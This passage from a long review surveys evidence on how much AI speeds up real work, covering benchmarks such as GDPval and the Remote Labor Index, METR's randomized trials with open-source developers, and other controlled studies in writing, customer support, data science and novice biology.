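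Length probably isn't the main reason for the low scores, although the apartment project is much longer than the other two. Models win less often on longer tasks in GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index do not fall as human working time increases, so it decided against calculating time horizons. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three benchmarks, yet models score much lower on it than on GDPval.

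The kind of output matters more, because a language model can produce a price quote mostly by handling text and numbers, but an apartment design also has to look right and fit the measurements. In the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, 17.6% of deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, and 45.6% were of poor quality. The few successes were mostly in audio and image work, writing, and collecting or displaying data. Some visual errors are easy to reduce. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and look at them before submitting, it did so in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. Together with other instructions, this raised its win rate by five percentage points.

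Errors also accumulate across the items of a large project, as they do across the steps of a long task. If an AI had a 95% chance of getting each of the apartment project's two dozen items right, it would get the whole project right only 29% of the time. A client may accept a small flaw, but 35.7% of the AI deliverables in the first tests were incomplete.

The lower scores on APEX-Agents have other causes. A GDPval request comes with the relevant files and usually explains what to do with them. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. APEX-Agents also includes irrelevant files that can distract the agent. Its grading is stricter too, since an answer that misses one essential point fails completely, while an imperfect answer on GDPval can still win if the human's answer is worse.

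### From a GDPval score to working time

None of these scores directly measures how much time AI would save, but Patwardhan and colleagues estimated this for GDPval. They considered an expert who asks a model once, checks the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough.

On average, the tasks took 404 minutes by hand, and checking a model's output took 109 minutes. GPT-5 finished its work about 90 times as fast as a person, but it succeeded 39% of the time, so an expert using it would finish only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. With GPT-4o, an older model that succeeded 12.5% of the time, the expert would be slower than without AI.

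The expert would be about 1.85 times as fast at the 74% that GPT-5.2 Pro later reached, if the other times stayed the same. This could be an underestimate, because much of the work that loses a comparison is usable or easy to repair. It could also be an overestimate, because the calculation leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the expert doesn't notice.

### Cheaper tests for more occupations

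GDPval covers fewer than 5% of US occupations. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* estimates that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce, and introduces a substitute that cost less than $1,000 to build. For the substitute, an AI model played a worker in a given occupation and wrote requests that such a worker might send to a chatbot. An AI judge then compared each tested model's answers with those of OpenAI's o3-mini.

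The researchers compared scores on the cheap tests with GDPval scores for 43 of GDPval's occupations. The average rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. In most comparisons, the cheap tests predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did. We should expect some agreement, since Zhu's factor analysis suggests that models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

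A GDPval task might ask for a legal brief, while the cheap test asks for help with the research. The cheap tests are therefore more useful for comparing models than for finding out whether a model can do an occupation's work. The researchers tested mostly older models and acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are better.

The same paper estimates how much time chatbots could save across almost all US occupations. An AI model again plays the worker, divides a task into steps and estimates the time saved on each. An older method, which rates the whole task at once, puts the time saved on taking restaurant reservations at 80% to 100%. The step-by-step estimate is at most 25%, because a chatbot that isn't connected to the restaurant's systems is little help with updating the waiting list or calling customers back.

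Under the new method, workers in 47% of occupations could save at least a quarter of the time on half or more of their tasks, compared with 69% under the older method. But nobody timed real workers. For 79% of the tasks with such predicted savings, people rarely or never used Anthropic's Claude. The researchers interpret this as unused potential, though it could also mean that some predictions are too high.

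### How quickly the low scores went out of date

Brand and Burnham, who reviewed the three benchmarks for Epoch AI in February 2026, expected models with higher scores to be more useful. But they thought the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do whole jobs. The AI receives a clear request and gets one attempt. It doesn't have to ask what the client wants, revise its work after feedback, or consider the company's strategy or other projects. Brand and Burnham expected that if models came close to perfect scores, professionals would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers had already begun to do.

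The best score on the Remote Labor Index was then about 4%, and Brand and Burnham expected it to take the longest to saturate. By July, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the earlier figure of 16.1%, which covered the 218 projects that evaluators could judge before the US government restricted access to the model.

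Chance doesn't explain the rise. With 240 projects, the 95% interval for Fable 5 is about 12% to 21%, compared with about 1% to 5% for the best agent at launch.

Better agent software explains some of the improvement. In the first tests, agents typically had an hour per project and few of the programs they needed. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticized their work until it found the result acceptable or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this second agent improved results but doesn't estimate how much each change contributed.

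The models themselves probably improved a lot too. According to Brand and Burnham, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after an earlier round of software improvements that included a longer time limit. In July, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of software, although Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

An AI that usually fails can cost more than a freelancer. If every attempt by Fable 5 cost the full $150 limit, each successful project would cost about $950, while the freelancers charged $633 on average. Most attempts cost less than the limit, but the client would also have to pay someone to find the one deliverable in six that is good enough.

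In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues described AI as "far from capable of autonomously performing the diverse demands of remote labor". That description fitted the agents they tested, but there was already a sign that it might not last. When evaluators compared pairs of AI deliverables, newer models generally did better than older ones, although almost all of their work was still unacceptable. The automation rate could not show this progress because it gives no credit for improvements in work that remains unacceptable. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described scores on its *Remote Labor Index* page as being in the low single digits.

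The rapid rise isn't a reliable guide to the next score either. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) grew about sevenfold between the launch and July 2026. If they grew sevenfold again, the automation rate would reach about 58%. But this projection assumes equally large improvements, and some of the earlier ones came from fixing an inadequate set-up, which can't be repeated.

Brand and Burnham's objection also applies when scores are high, because the projects that Fable 5 completed are just as self-contained as those that earlier agents failed. Mazeika and colleagues themselves note that an AI with an automation rate of 100% might still do worse than people on the work they left out, such as tutoring a client or managing a team's project.

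## The 2025 trial in which AI slowed developers, and its sequel

OpenAI's estimate that GPT-5 makes an expert 1.12 times as fast is calculated from separate averages, whereas a randomized trial can measure working time directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known such trial, run by METR. Experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet they believed that AI had saved them time. A larger trial that METR started a few months later suggests that AI does save time, but METR considers the data unreliable.

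### How the trial worked

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than 1.1 million lines of code. Like the payroll firm's senior developer, they were working on an old program they knew well.

Each developer listed bug fixes, new features and other real tasks they wanted to work on anyway, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, using AI couldn't make the results look better by, for instance, leading them to split one task into several small ones.

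On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid for the editor and gave a short live training session.

Developers reported their own active working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for but not the days spent waiting for the review. They usually recorded their screens too, which let METR check their reports. On tasks where METR could compare the two, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the reported times.

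Some tasks are much longer than others, and a coin flip can put more of the long ones in one group. METR therefore used the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty. It fitted the equation

log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F* + ε,

where *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *AI* is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. The error term ε covers everything else that affects the time. The effect of allowing AI is exp(β) − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.174. Without the adjustment, average time was 34% higher with AI, partly because the tasks that allowed AI had longer forecasts to begin with (116 minutes versus 106).

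### What people expected and what happened

In this table, a negative number means that people finish faster with AI.

| Source of the estimate | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The 95% interval for the measured result is +2% to +39%. METR had given the outside experts a detailed description of the study and offered them money for accurate forecasts. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown.

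The developers misjudged the overall benefit of AI, but they were otherwise fairly good at judging their work. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help. It did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings, and it slowed them down most where they expected the smallest.

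One participant's experience suggests how such a mistake can arise. He was the only active maintainer of a program that imitates a web browser, and he did 19 tasks for the study, nine of them with AI. When he had an agent write many similar tests, they didn't match the style of the existing ones, so he kept checking its work and rewriting his instructions. Eventually it produced three or four good tests in a row, but then it went off course and he had to start a new session. He enjoyed steering the agent more than writing nearly identical code himself, but in hindsight he didn't think it was faster.

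He also wondered whether he had been unlucky with the coin flips. One task with AI took him more than four hours instead of the 30 minutes he had forecast, but he had also overestimated some tasks without AI and underestimated others. Nobody can tell from a single task how long it would have taken under the other condition, so the trial relies on averages.

### Explanations for the slowdown

Developers could always ignore the AI, so having access to it should not have slowed them down if they had judged its usefulness correctly. Becker and colleagues think too much optimism led developers to keep using it when it didn't help. This is one of 20 possible explanations they examined. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or insufficient evidence for the other nine.

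The other four supported explanations concern the developers' knowledge and the AI's limitations. Developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. They reported that AI did worse in large and complex projects, and that it lacked knowledge nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line of code has to stay so that older software keeps working. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to its code. One developer told METR that he "wasted at least an hour" trying to use AI before deleting the result and doing the work himself.

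Screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when they used AI. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more.

The extra time might have produced better or more extensive work. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour on tasks with AI, but more code isn't necessarily more useful. They spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after a review with AI and 9 without, which doesn't suggest higher quality. Both differences could be due to chance. Or developers may have accepted a loss of speed because working with AI took less effort. Some said it did, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the study.

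Several possible flaws in the experiment do not seem to explain the slowdown. Developers used no AI on about 16% of the tasks that allowed it, and they used it in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks that prohibited it. Both made the two groups of tasks more alike, so they are more likely to have hidden part of an effect than to have created one. Some developers did not finish all their assigned tasks, but the slowdown was still 21% among those who did.

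### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and tasks done by the same person are not independent evidence. Lijo (2026) reanalyzed METR's public data in *Counting the Bandages* and reproduced the 19% slowdown and METR's interval. But when he used a method designed for small numbers of participants, he got an interval from −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes no effect. He notes that METR reports results under several such corrections, and treats the difference as a sign of how sensitive the interval is to the choice of method, without concluding that METR was wrong.

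This objection weakens the claim that AI slowed the developers down. It is a much weaker defense of the forecasts, because even the wider interval excludes both the 20% time saving the developers believed in and the almost 40% the experts predicted.

Lijo also shows that the size of the reported slowdown depends on the kind of average. METR's equation measures the typical proportional change per task, which gives 19%, while total hours rose by about 24%. Neither figure shows how many tasks AI helped with, because each task was done only once. The data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The trial was also too small to reliably detect modest effects. Lijo estimates that METR would have needed about 1,350 tasks, and proportionally more developers, to have a good chance of detecting a 10% slowdown.

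Other critics point out that people who have known a project for years have the least to gain from AI. Becker and colleagues agree, and write that their results are consistent with AI saving developers a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. They do not claim that the work they studied is typical of most software development. This limits how far the trial's results can be generalized, but a forecast of AI's economic effect also has to cover senior developers working on old software.

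The objection about lack of practice is harder to settle. Although 93% of the developers had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor, and those who had slowed down about as much as the others. Excluding up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did made little difference, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use. AI did speed up the one developer who had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor. But one person is too few to show that practice was responsible, and someone with that much experience may also have become slower without AI. The maintainer of the browser program had little experience with agents, but thought the training was enough and doubted that inexperience explained much of the slowdown.

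The trial also tested tools that soon became outdated. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, usually with one agent at a time. Becker and colleagues expected that better models could speed up the same people on the same projects.

### The second trial

METR began testing this in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report data from 57 developers, 143 repositories (collections of a project's code) and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. As before, developers submitted tasks and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on.

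AI changed the returning developers' working time by an estimated −18% (95% interval −38% to +9%) and the new developers' by −4% (−15% to +9%), where negative means faster. At the first estimate, a task that takes a returning developer 100 minutes without AI would take about 82 with it, a speedup factor of about 1.22. The estimate for the new developers corresponds to a factor of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound on coding uplift.

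Both intervals include zero effect. The +19% and −18% estimates also come from different groups, since six of the original 16 developers did not return. AI may have improved, but it may also have suited the returning developers better or worse than average. Lijo estimates a −25% change in total hours for the returning developers, so the choice of average matters here too.

Later accounts have misread these numbers in opposite ways. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) states that the sequel left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", although it had changed from a 19% slowdown to an 18% time saving. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns about posts that present the 18% saving as proven, a claim METR does not make.

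### Why METR distrusts the new data

By late 2025, agents such as Claude Code had become common among open-source developers, and many no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some stayed out of the trial for this reason. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

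Suppose the payroll firm's developer has ten bugs that would each take an hour to fix without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on five of them and 60% on the other five. If she submits only the first five, the trial will measure a 10% saving, although AI would save 35% across all ten.

This reasoning assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with most. The first trial partly supports this, because AI did not slow developers down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings. But the same developers greatly overestimated the benefit, so the savings they expect on the missing tasks are poor evidence of how large the bias is.

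The table lists the main problems and the direction in which each one probably shifts the estimate.

| Problem | Probable effect on the measured saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who rely most on AI refuse to take part | Too small |
| Participants keep back tasks on which they expect AI to help a lot | Too small |
| Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour, so working without AI became less attractive | Too small, because it adds to both kinds of selection |
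| Some participants leave tasks unfinished when they may not use AI | Too small, if they abandon the ones that would take longest |
| Developers run several agents, or do other work while an agent runs | Unclear |

The last problem affects the recorded times themselves. A developer who spends 40 minutes on another job while an agent works, and counts those minutes towards the agent's task, will understate the time saved. She will overstate it if she leaves out the time she spends switching between tasks and checking on several agents.

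Some developers also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Others had begun to choose different tasks to suit AI's strengths, so the time they saved may not have produced an equal gain in value.

METR (2026) thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on AI's benefit for these developers. The selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing developers are the heaviest users of AI. Based partly on conversations with participants, METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

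### Asking people instead

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, about how much AI had changed their work. Respondents didn't have to give up AI to take part. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Median answers to three questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for jobs that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate display for data that hardly matter.

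These numbers are much higher than those from METR's second trial, but the survey covered different people, most of whom answered when newer tools were available. The error that METR found in 2025 can't simply be removed from them, because the result depends on how that error is measured. Developers in 2025 believed they needed 20% less time but needed 19% more, an error of 39 percentage points. Being three times as fast means needing 67% less time, and subtracting 39 points leaves a saving of 28%, or a speed of about 1.4 times. But the 2025 developers also overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing 3 by 1.5 gives 2. Both corrections are valid only if people's errors have stayed the same.

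METR found other reasons for caution. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR tentatively explains this by their knowledge of the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, though they may also have overreacted to that gap or do different kinds of work. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

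The sample was not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. The median respondent estimated a 1.3-times gain in value for March 2025, a year earlier. This is similar to the speedup of about 1.25 times that developers in the first trial believed they had at the time. Their measured speed had fallen, so people's estimates can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

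Later self-reports are higher still. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes polls in which Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because individual productivity gains are not the same as a speedup for the whole company.

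### Trials that people will still join

METR has looked for methods that don't depend on people's impressions of their own speed. In one attempt, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR had a language model read 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time people actually spent gave savings factors from about 1.5 to 13. But the transcripts cover only tasks for which people chose to use the agent, and the time without AI is still only the model's guess.

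METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, reports a small trial that avoids two of the problems with the second trial. Every participant did the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks best suited to AI. Everyone also had AI, which removed the main reason for refusing to take part. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

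The 1.8-fold speedup is the gain from replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5. It can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown or the 18% saving, because nobody in this trial worked without AI. Fable 5 would make people 3.6 times as fast as they were without AI if Opus 4.6 had already doubled their speed, but 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 had made no difference. The task also had a clear goal that participants could measure by running the program, whereas in much of the first trial's work, a change had to fit a large project and satisfy a human reviewer.

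## Other controlled studies of people working with AI

METR's 2025 trial found a slowdown, but in most other experiments, people with AI worked faster or produced more. However, the best-known of these other experiments tested models from 2022 and 2023, mostly on work quite different from maintaining a large program.

### Experiments with early models

The figure of 55.8% comes from a trial in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and randomly chose which of them got Copilot. Those with Copilot finished in 71 minutes on average, and the others in 161. Everyone did the same task, succeeded by passing 12 tests they could see, and earned more for finishing faster. The averages cover only the 70 people who finished.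 Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. *Vibe Coding* calls 55.8% the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it reviews.

On average, these programmers guessed that Copilot raised productivity by 35%, well below the measured effect, whereas METR's developers overestimated AI's effect on their productivity.

AI also produced large gains on writing tasks. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short assignments, such as press releases and delicate emails, in early 2023. Access to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, cut the average time by 40%, from 27 minutes to about 16, and raised graded quality by 18%. Most users submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing.

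*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a software firm that introduced an AI assistant to different workers at different times. The assistant suggested replies during chats. Workers who had it resolved 15% more issues an hour (nearly 14% in an earlier version of the paper). The firm didn't choose at random who got the assistant first, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomized trial. Workers kept some of their gains when the assistant was down, so they had probably learned from it.

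AI had smaller effects in studies of programmers' everyday work than in the web-server trial. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that in field experiments by Cui and colleagues at three companies, developers with AI completed 26% more tasks on average. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomized trial inside a company, found that AI made developers about 21% faster.

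### Whether better models make people faster

All these studies compare AI with no AI. Forecasters who extrapolate benchmark scores also need to know whether a better model helps people more than a worse one. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (December 2025), the economist Ali Merali tests this directly.

Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mainly through an online research platform, and randomly assigned each of them one of 13 language models or no AI. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and experienced professionals graded the results on a scale from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable result, or $30 if it received a grade of at least 5.

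To measure progress in AI, Merali used each model's release date. He fitted the equation

log *T* = α + β × *M* + *c* + ε,

where *T* is again working time and ε the error term, *M* is the number of months between November 2022 and the model's release, and *c* adjusts for the profession and task. People without AI count as *M* = 0. The estimate of β is about −0.007, so a model released a year later goes with a change in working time of exp(12β) − 1, or about −8%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about −15% to −0.5%.

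That rate is slow compared with the growth in capability. Merali estimates that the computing power used to train models grew about sixfold a year. At a doubling time of seven months, METR's time horizon more than triples in a year.

Even the 8% may overstate the effect of better models, because about a third of the participants had no AI. If even the old models saved time, including these people would make the fitted line slope downwards even when newer models were no better than older ones. Merali avoids this problem in a separate calculation that covers only people with AI and uses training compute instead of release dates. Ten times as much compute went with about 6% less working time, but the interval runs from 16% less to 6% more, so the experiment is compatible with better models having made no difference to speed.

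Merali also compares analytical tasks, such as interpreting a statistical test, with "agentic" ones that require several steps in other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Working time fell by 10.7% per year of model progress on analytical tasks and by 4.8% on agentic ones, though the second figure could be due to chance. But after adjustment for participants' backgrounds and abilities, both estimates are about 10%, so the experiment gives little evidence that model progress speeds up the two kinds of task at different rates.

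There is better evidence that AI helped more with analytical tasks than with agentic ones, regardless of the model's age. It raised earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks and $0.34 on agentic ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.043). But participants had only a text chatbot with few tools, so they had to do most of the steps themselves. An agent that can operate a spreadsheet might help much more.

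The results for quality are harder to reconcile with forecasts based on benchmark scores. Merali had experts grade the models' own answers to the analytical tasks. These answers improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People working without AI averaged 3.5, and people with AI averaged about 4.3, whether their model was weak or strong. Those with the strongest models therefore handed in worse work than the models produced alone.

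Merali concludes that people bring the quality of the work back towards their own standard, but he didn't test how this happens. Participants might have edited good answers badly, asked poor questions or used the model for only part of the task. In the writing experiment, by contrast, people who used ChatGPT got about the same grades as its unedited output. A firm could avoid the loss in quality by letting the model work alone, but it would then need another way to catch the model's mistakes.

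Merali forecasts from these results that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. He uses Acemoglu's version of Hulten's theorem, multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects (19.9%) by labor's share of costs (0.57) and by the average gain on those tasks. He starts from a gain of 81%, which he calculates from base earnings per minute, and assumes that working time will keep falling by 8% a year.

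The 81% figure depends heavily on the choice of average. Mean working time was 26.7 minutes without AI and 25.0 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Earnings per minute give more weight to the fastest people, since someone who earns $15 in 5 minutes counts for six times as much as someone who earns it in 30. If Merali had started from the 7% gain in speed that the mean times imply, the same calculation would have given a forecast of about 7% instead of 20%. Neither calculation includes the benefit of better quality.

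METR measured a 1.8-fold speed-up between Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, both released in 2026, which suggests a much stronger link between capability and speed than Merali's study does. METR's participants used agents for hours, whereas Merali's used chatbots for less than half an hour. Either the type of tool or the time spent using it could explain the larger gain, and no experiment has separated their effects.

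### Novices in a biology laboratory

By mid-2025, frontier models did very well on biology benchmarks. One outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The study tested whether such models also help novices answer benchmark questions. On eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results.

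In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this help carries over to physical work, partly because of concern that AI could help untrained people misuse biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks without a teacher. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The people judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

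Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small for such a hard sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 27% and 12%. They clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with AI. But their forecast also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial's interval doesn't exclude that.

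Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, though the unplanned analysis is weaker evidence than a planned one would have been.

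The ratio was much higher in the computer-based study (4.16) than in the study of physical work (1.42), even though both used models of the same generation. The studies measured different things with different people, so the ratios don't estimate the same effect. They still suggest that AI can help people much more with benchmark questions than with physical work.

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. The second is that participants used the models badly. For example, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture. However, heavier users didn't do better on the one task where enough people succeeded to check. The trial didn't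 test either explanation experimentally, but Zhang and colleagues also found that models alone often beat the novices who used them.

Researchers commonly call such experiments uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

### Why the results differ

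The table lists the main results, with 95% intervals for some of them. A negative change in time means that people worked faster.

| Setting | Participants | AI | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-server task | 95 freelancers | GitHub Copilot, 2022 | Time | −55.8% (−89% to −21%) |
| Writing tasks | 453 professionals | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | Time | −40% |
| Customer support | 5,172 workers | Assistant using a GPT model | Issues resolved per hour | +15% |
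| Software at three companies | Developers | Early coding tools | Completed tasks | +26% |
| Consulting, data analysis, management | Over 500 professionals | 13 language models | Time, per year of model progress | −8% (−15% to −0.5%) |
| Biology on a computer | 57 novices | Mid-2025 models | Accuracy | × 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Biology in a laboratory | 153 novices | Mid-2025 models | Completing the core sequence | × 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

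The percentages are not directly comparable because one measures time saved and the other measures extra tasks completed. Someone who needs 55.8% less time can do about 2.3 times as much in an hour, and someone who completes 26% more tasks in the same hours needs about 21% less time for each. In the same units, the three-company result is well under half the earlier one, though *Vibe Coding* describes it as roughly half.

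The largest time savings came from short tasks that researchers had fully specified. METR's developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and much of the knowledge they needed wasn't in any instructions. Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in real jobs because their assignments required neither knowledge of a particular company nor precise facts. It is plausible that the kind of task explains the difference in time savings, but none of these studies gave the same people both kinds. The trials also differ in their participants, tools and dates, any of which could contribute.

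Several studies tested whether AI's effect depends on workers' skill or experience. In customer support, less skilled and less experienced workers resolved about 30% more issues an hour with AI, while the best workers got little faster and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. In the writing experiment, people who had scored poorly on a first task gained most from ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues report the same pattern among programmers, though their result could be due to chance (p = 0.06). *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that the weakest fifth of workers followed 39% of the AI's suggestions and the strongest fifth followed 18%.

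But the laboratory trial shows that inexperience alone doesn't guarantee a large gain. A new support worker can send a suggested reply unchanged, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to judge the advice and then carry it out by hand. This may explain the difference, though it is a guess based on two very different studies. Other research has found that AI helps experts more than beginners. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI may narrow differences in skill when time is short and widen them when there is more time.

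Whether a study reports a gain can depend on which outcome it measures. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Liu and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran an experiment with 11 teaching assistants on a university course. The assistants received AI drafts of feedback, which they could edit, for a random selection of student submissions. When they had a draft, they gave more feedback but also spent more time on it. A study that measured only time would have reported that AI slowed them down, even though the students may well have been better off.

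### Few trials with 2026 models

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* notes that research on AI and productivity has mostly examined first-generation tools, which complete a line of code or answer questions in a chat. Controlled studies of the agents that people used in 2026 are rare. METR's trial with Fable 5 is one, but it had no group that worked without AI.

Ma and colleagues had no such group either. They watched 20 professionals use an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a task that a large software company had set for applicants to a data-science job. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave. The data didn't record who had left, a gap noted in the instructions, so participants had to construct a substitute.

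Without human guidance, the agent tended to build a circular model. It invented a label for "likely to leave" from facts such as an employee's working pattern, then used the same facts to predict the label, so the model's high accuracy was meaningless. Of the 15 submissions that contained a trained model, 11 had this flaw.

People who delegated more finished more of the task, so a study that counted only finished work would have ranked the heaviest delegators first. But they were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work, but they finished less. With 20 participants, these are only associations, and the time limit probably made it harder to both finish and get a valid solution, since applicants for the job had been given several days.

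## Why faster tasks need not mean more valuable output

Even a reliable measurement of the time AI saves on a task doesn't show how much more valuable a person's output becomes. People may spend the saved time on work that matters less than what they did before, and other parts of the job may take just as long. Economic theory offers ways to estimate both effects, and researchers can now compare some of its predictions with records from software projects.

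### Three measures of the same gain

When AI makes some tasks quicker, people tend to do more of them, which economists call substitution. In May 2026, METR distinguished three kinds of uplift that give different answers once this happens. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster people could do the work they did before they had AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the work they do now would take without AI. Uplift in value is the factor by which the value of their output rises. Under certain assumptions,

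uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. Without AI, each takes an hour, so she completes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still splits her day equally, so she now completes four documents and eight pull requests. With AI, her old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 8/6, or +33%. Her new tasks would take twelve hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 12/8, or +50%.

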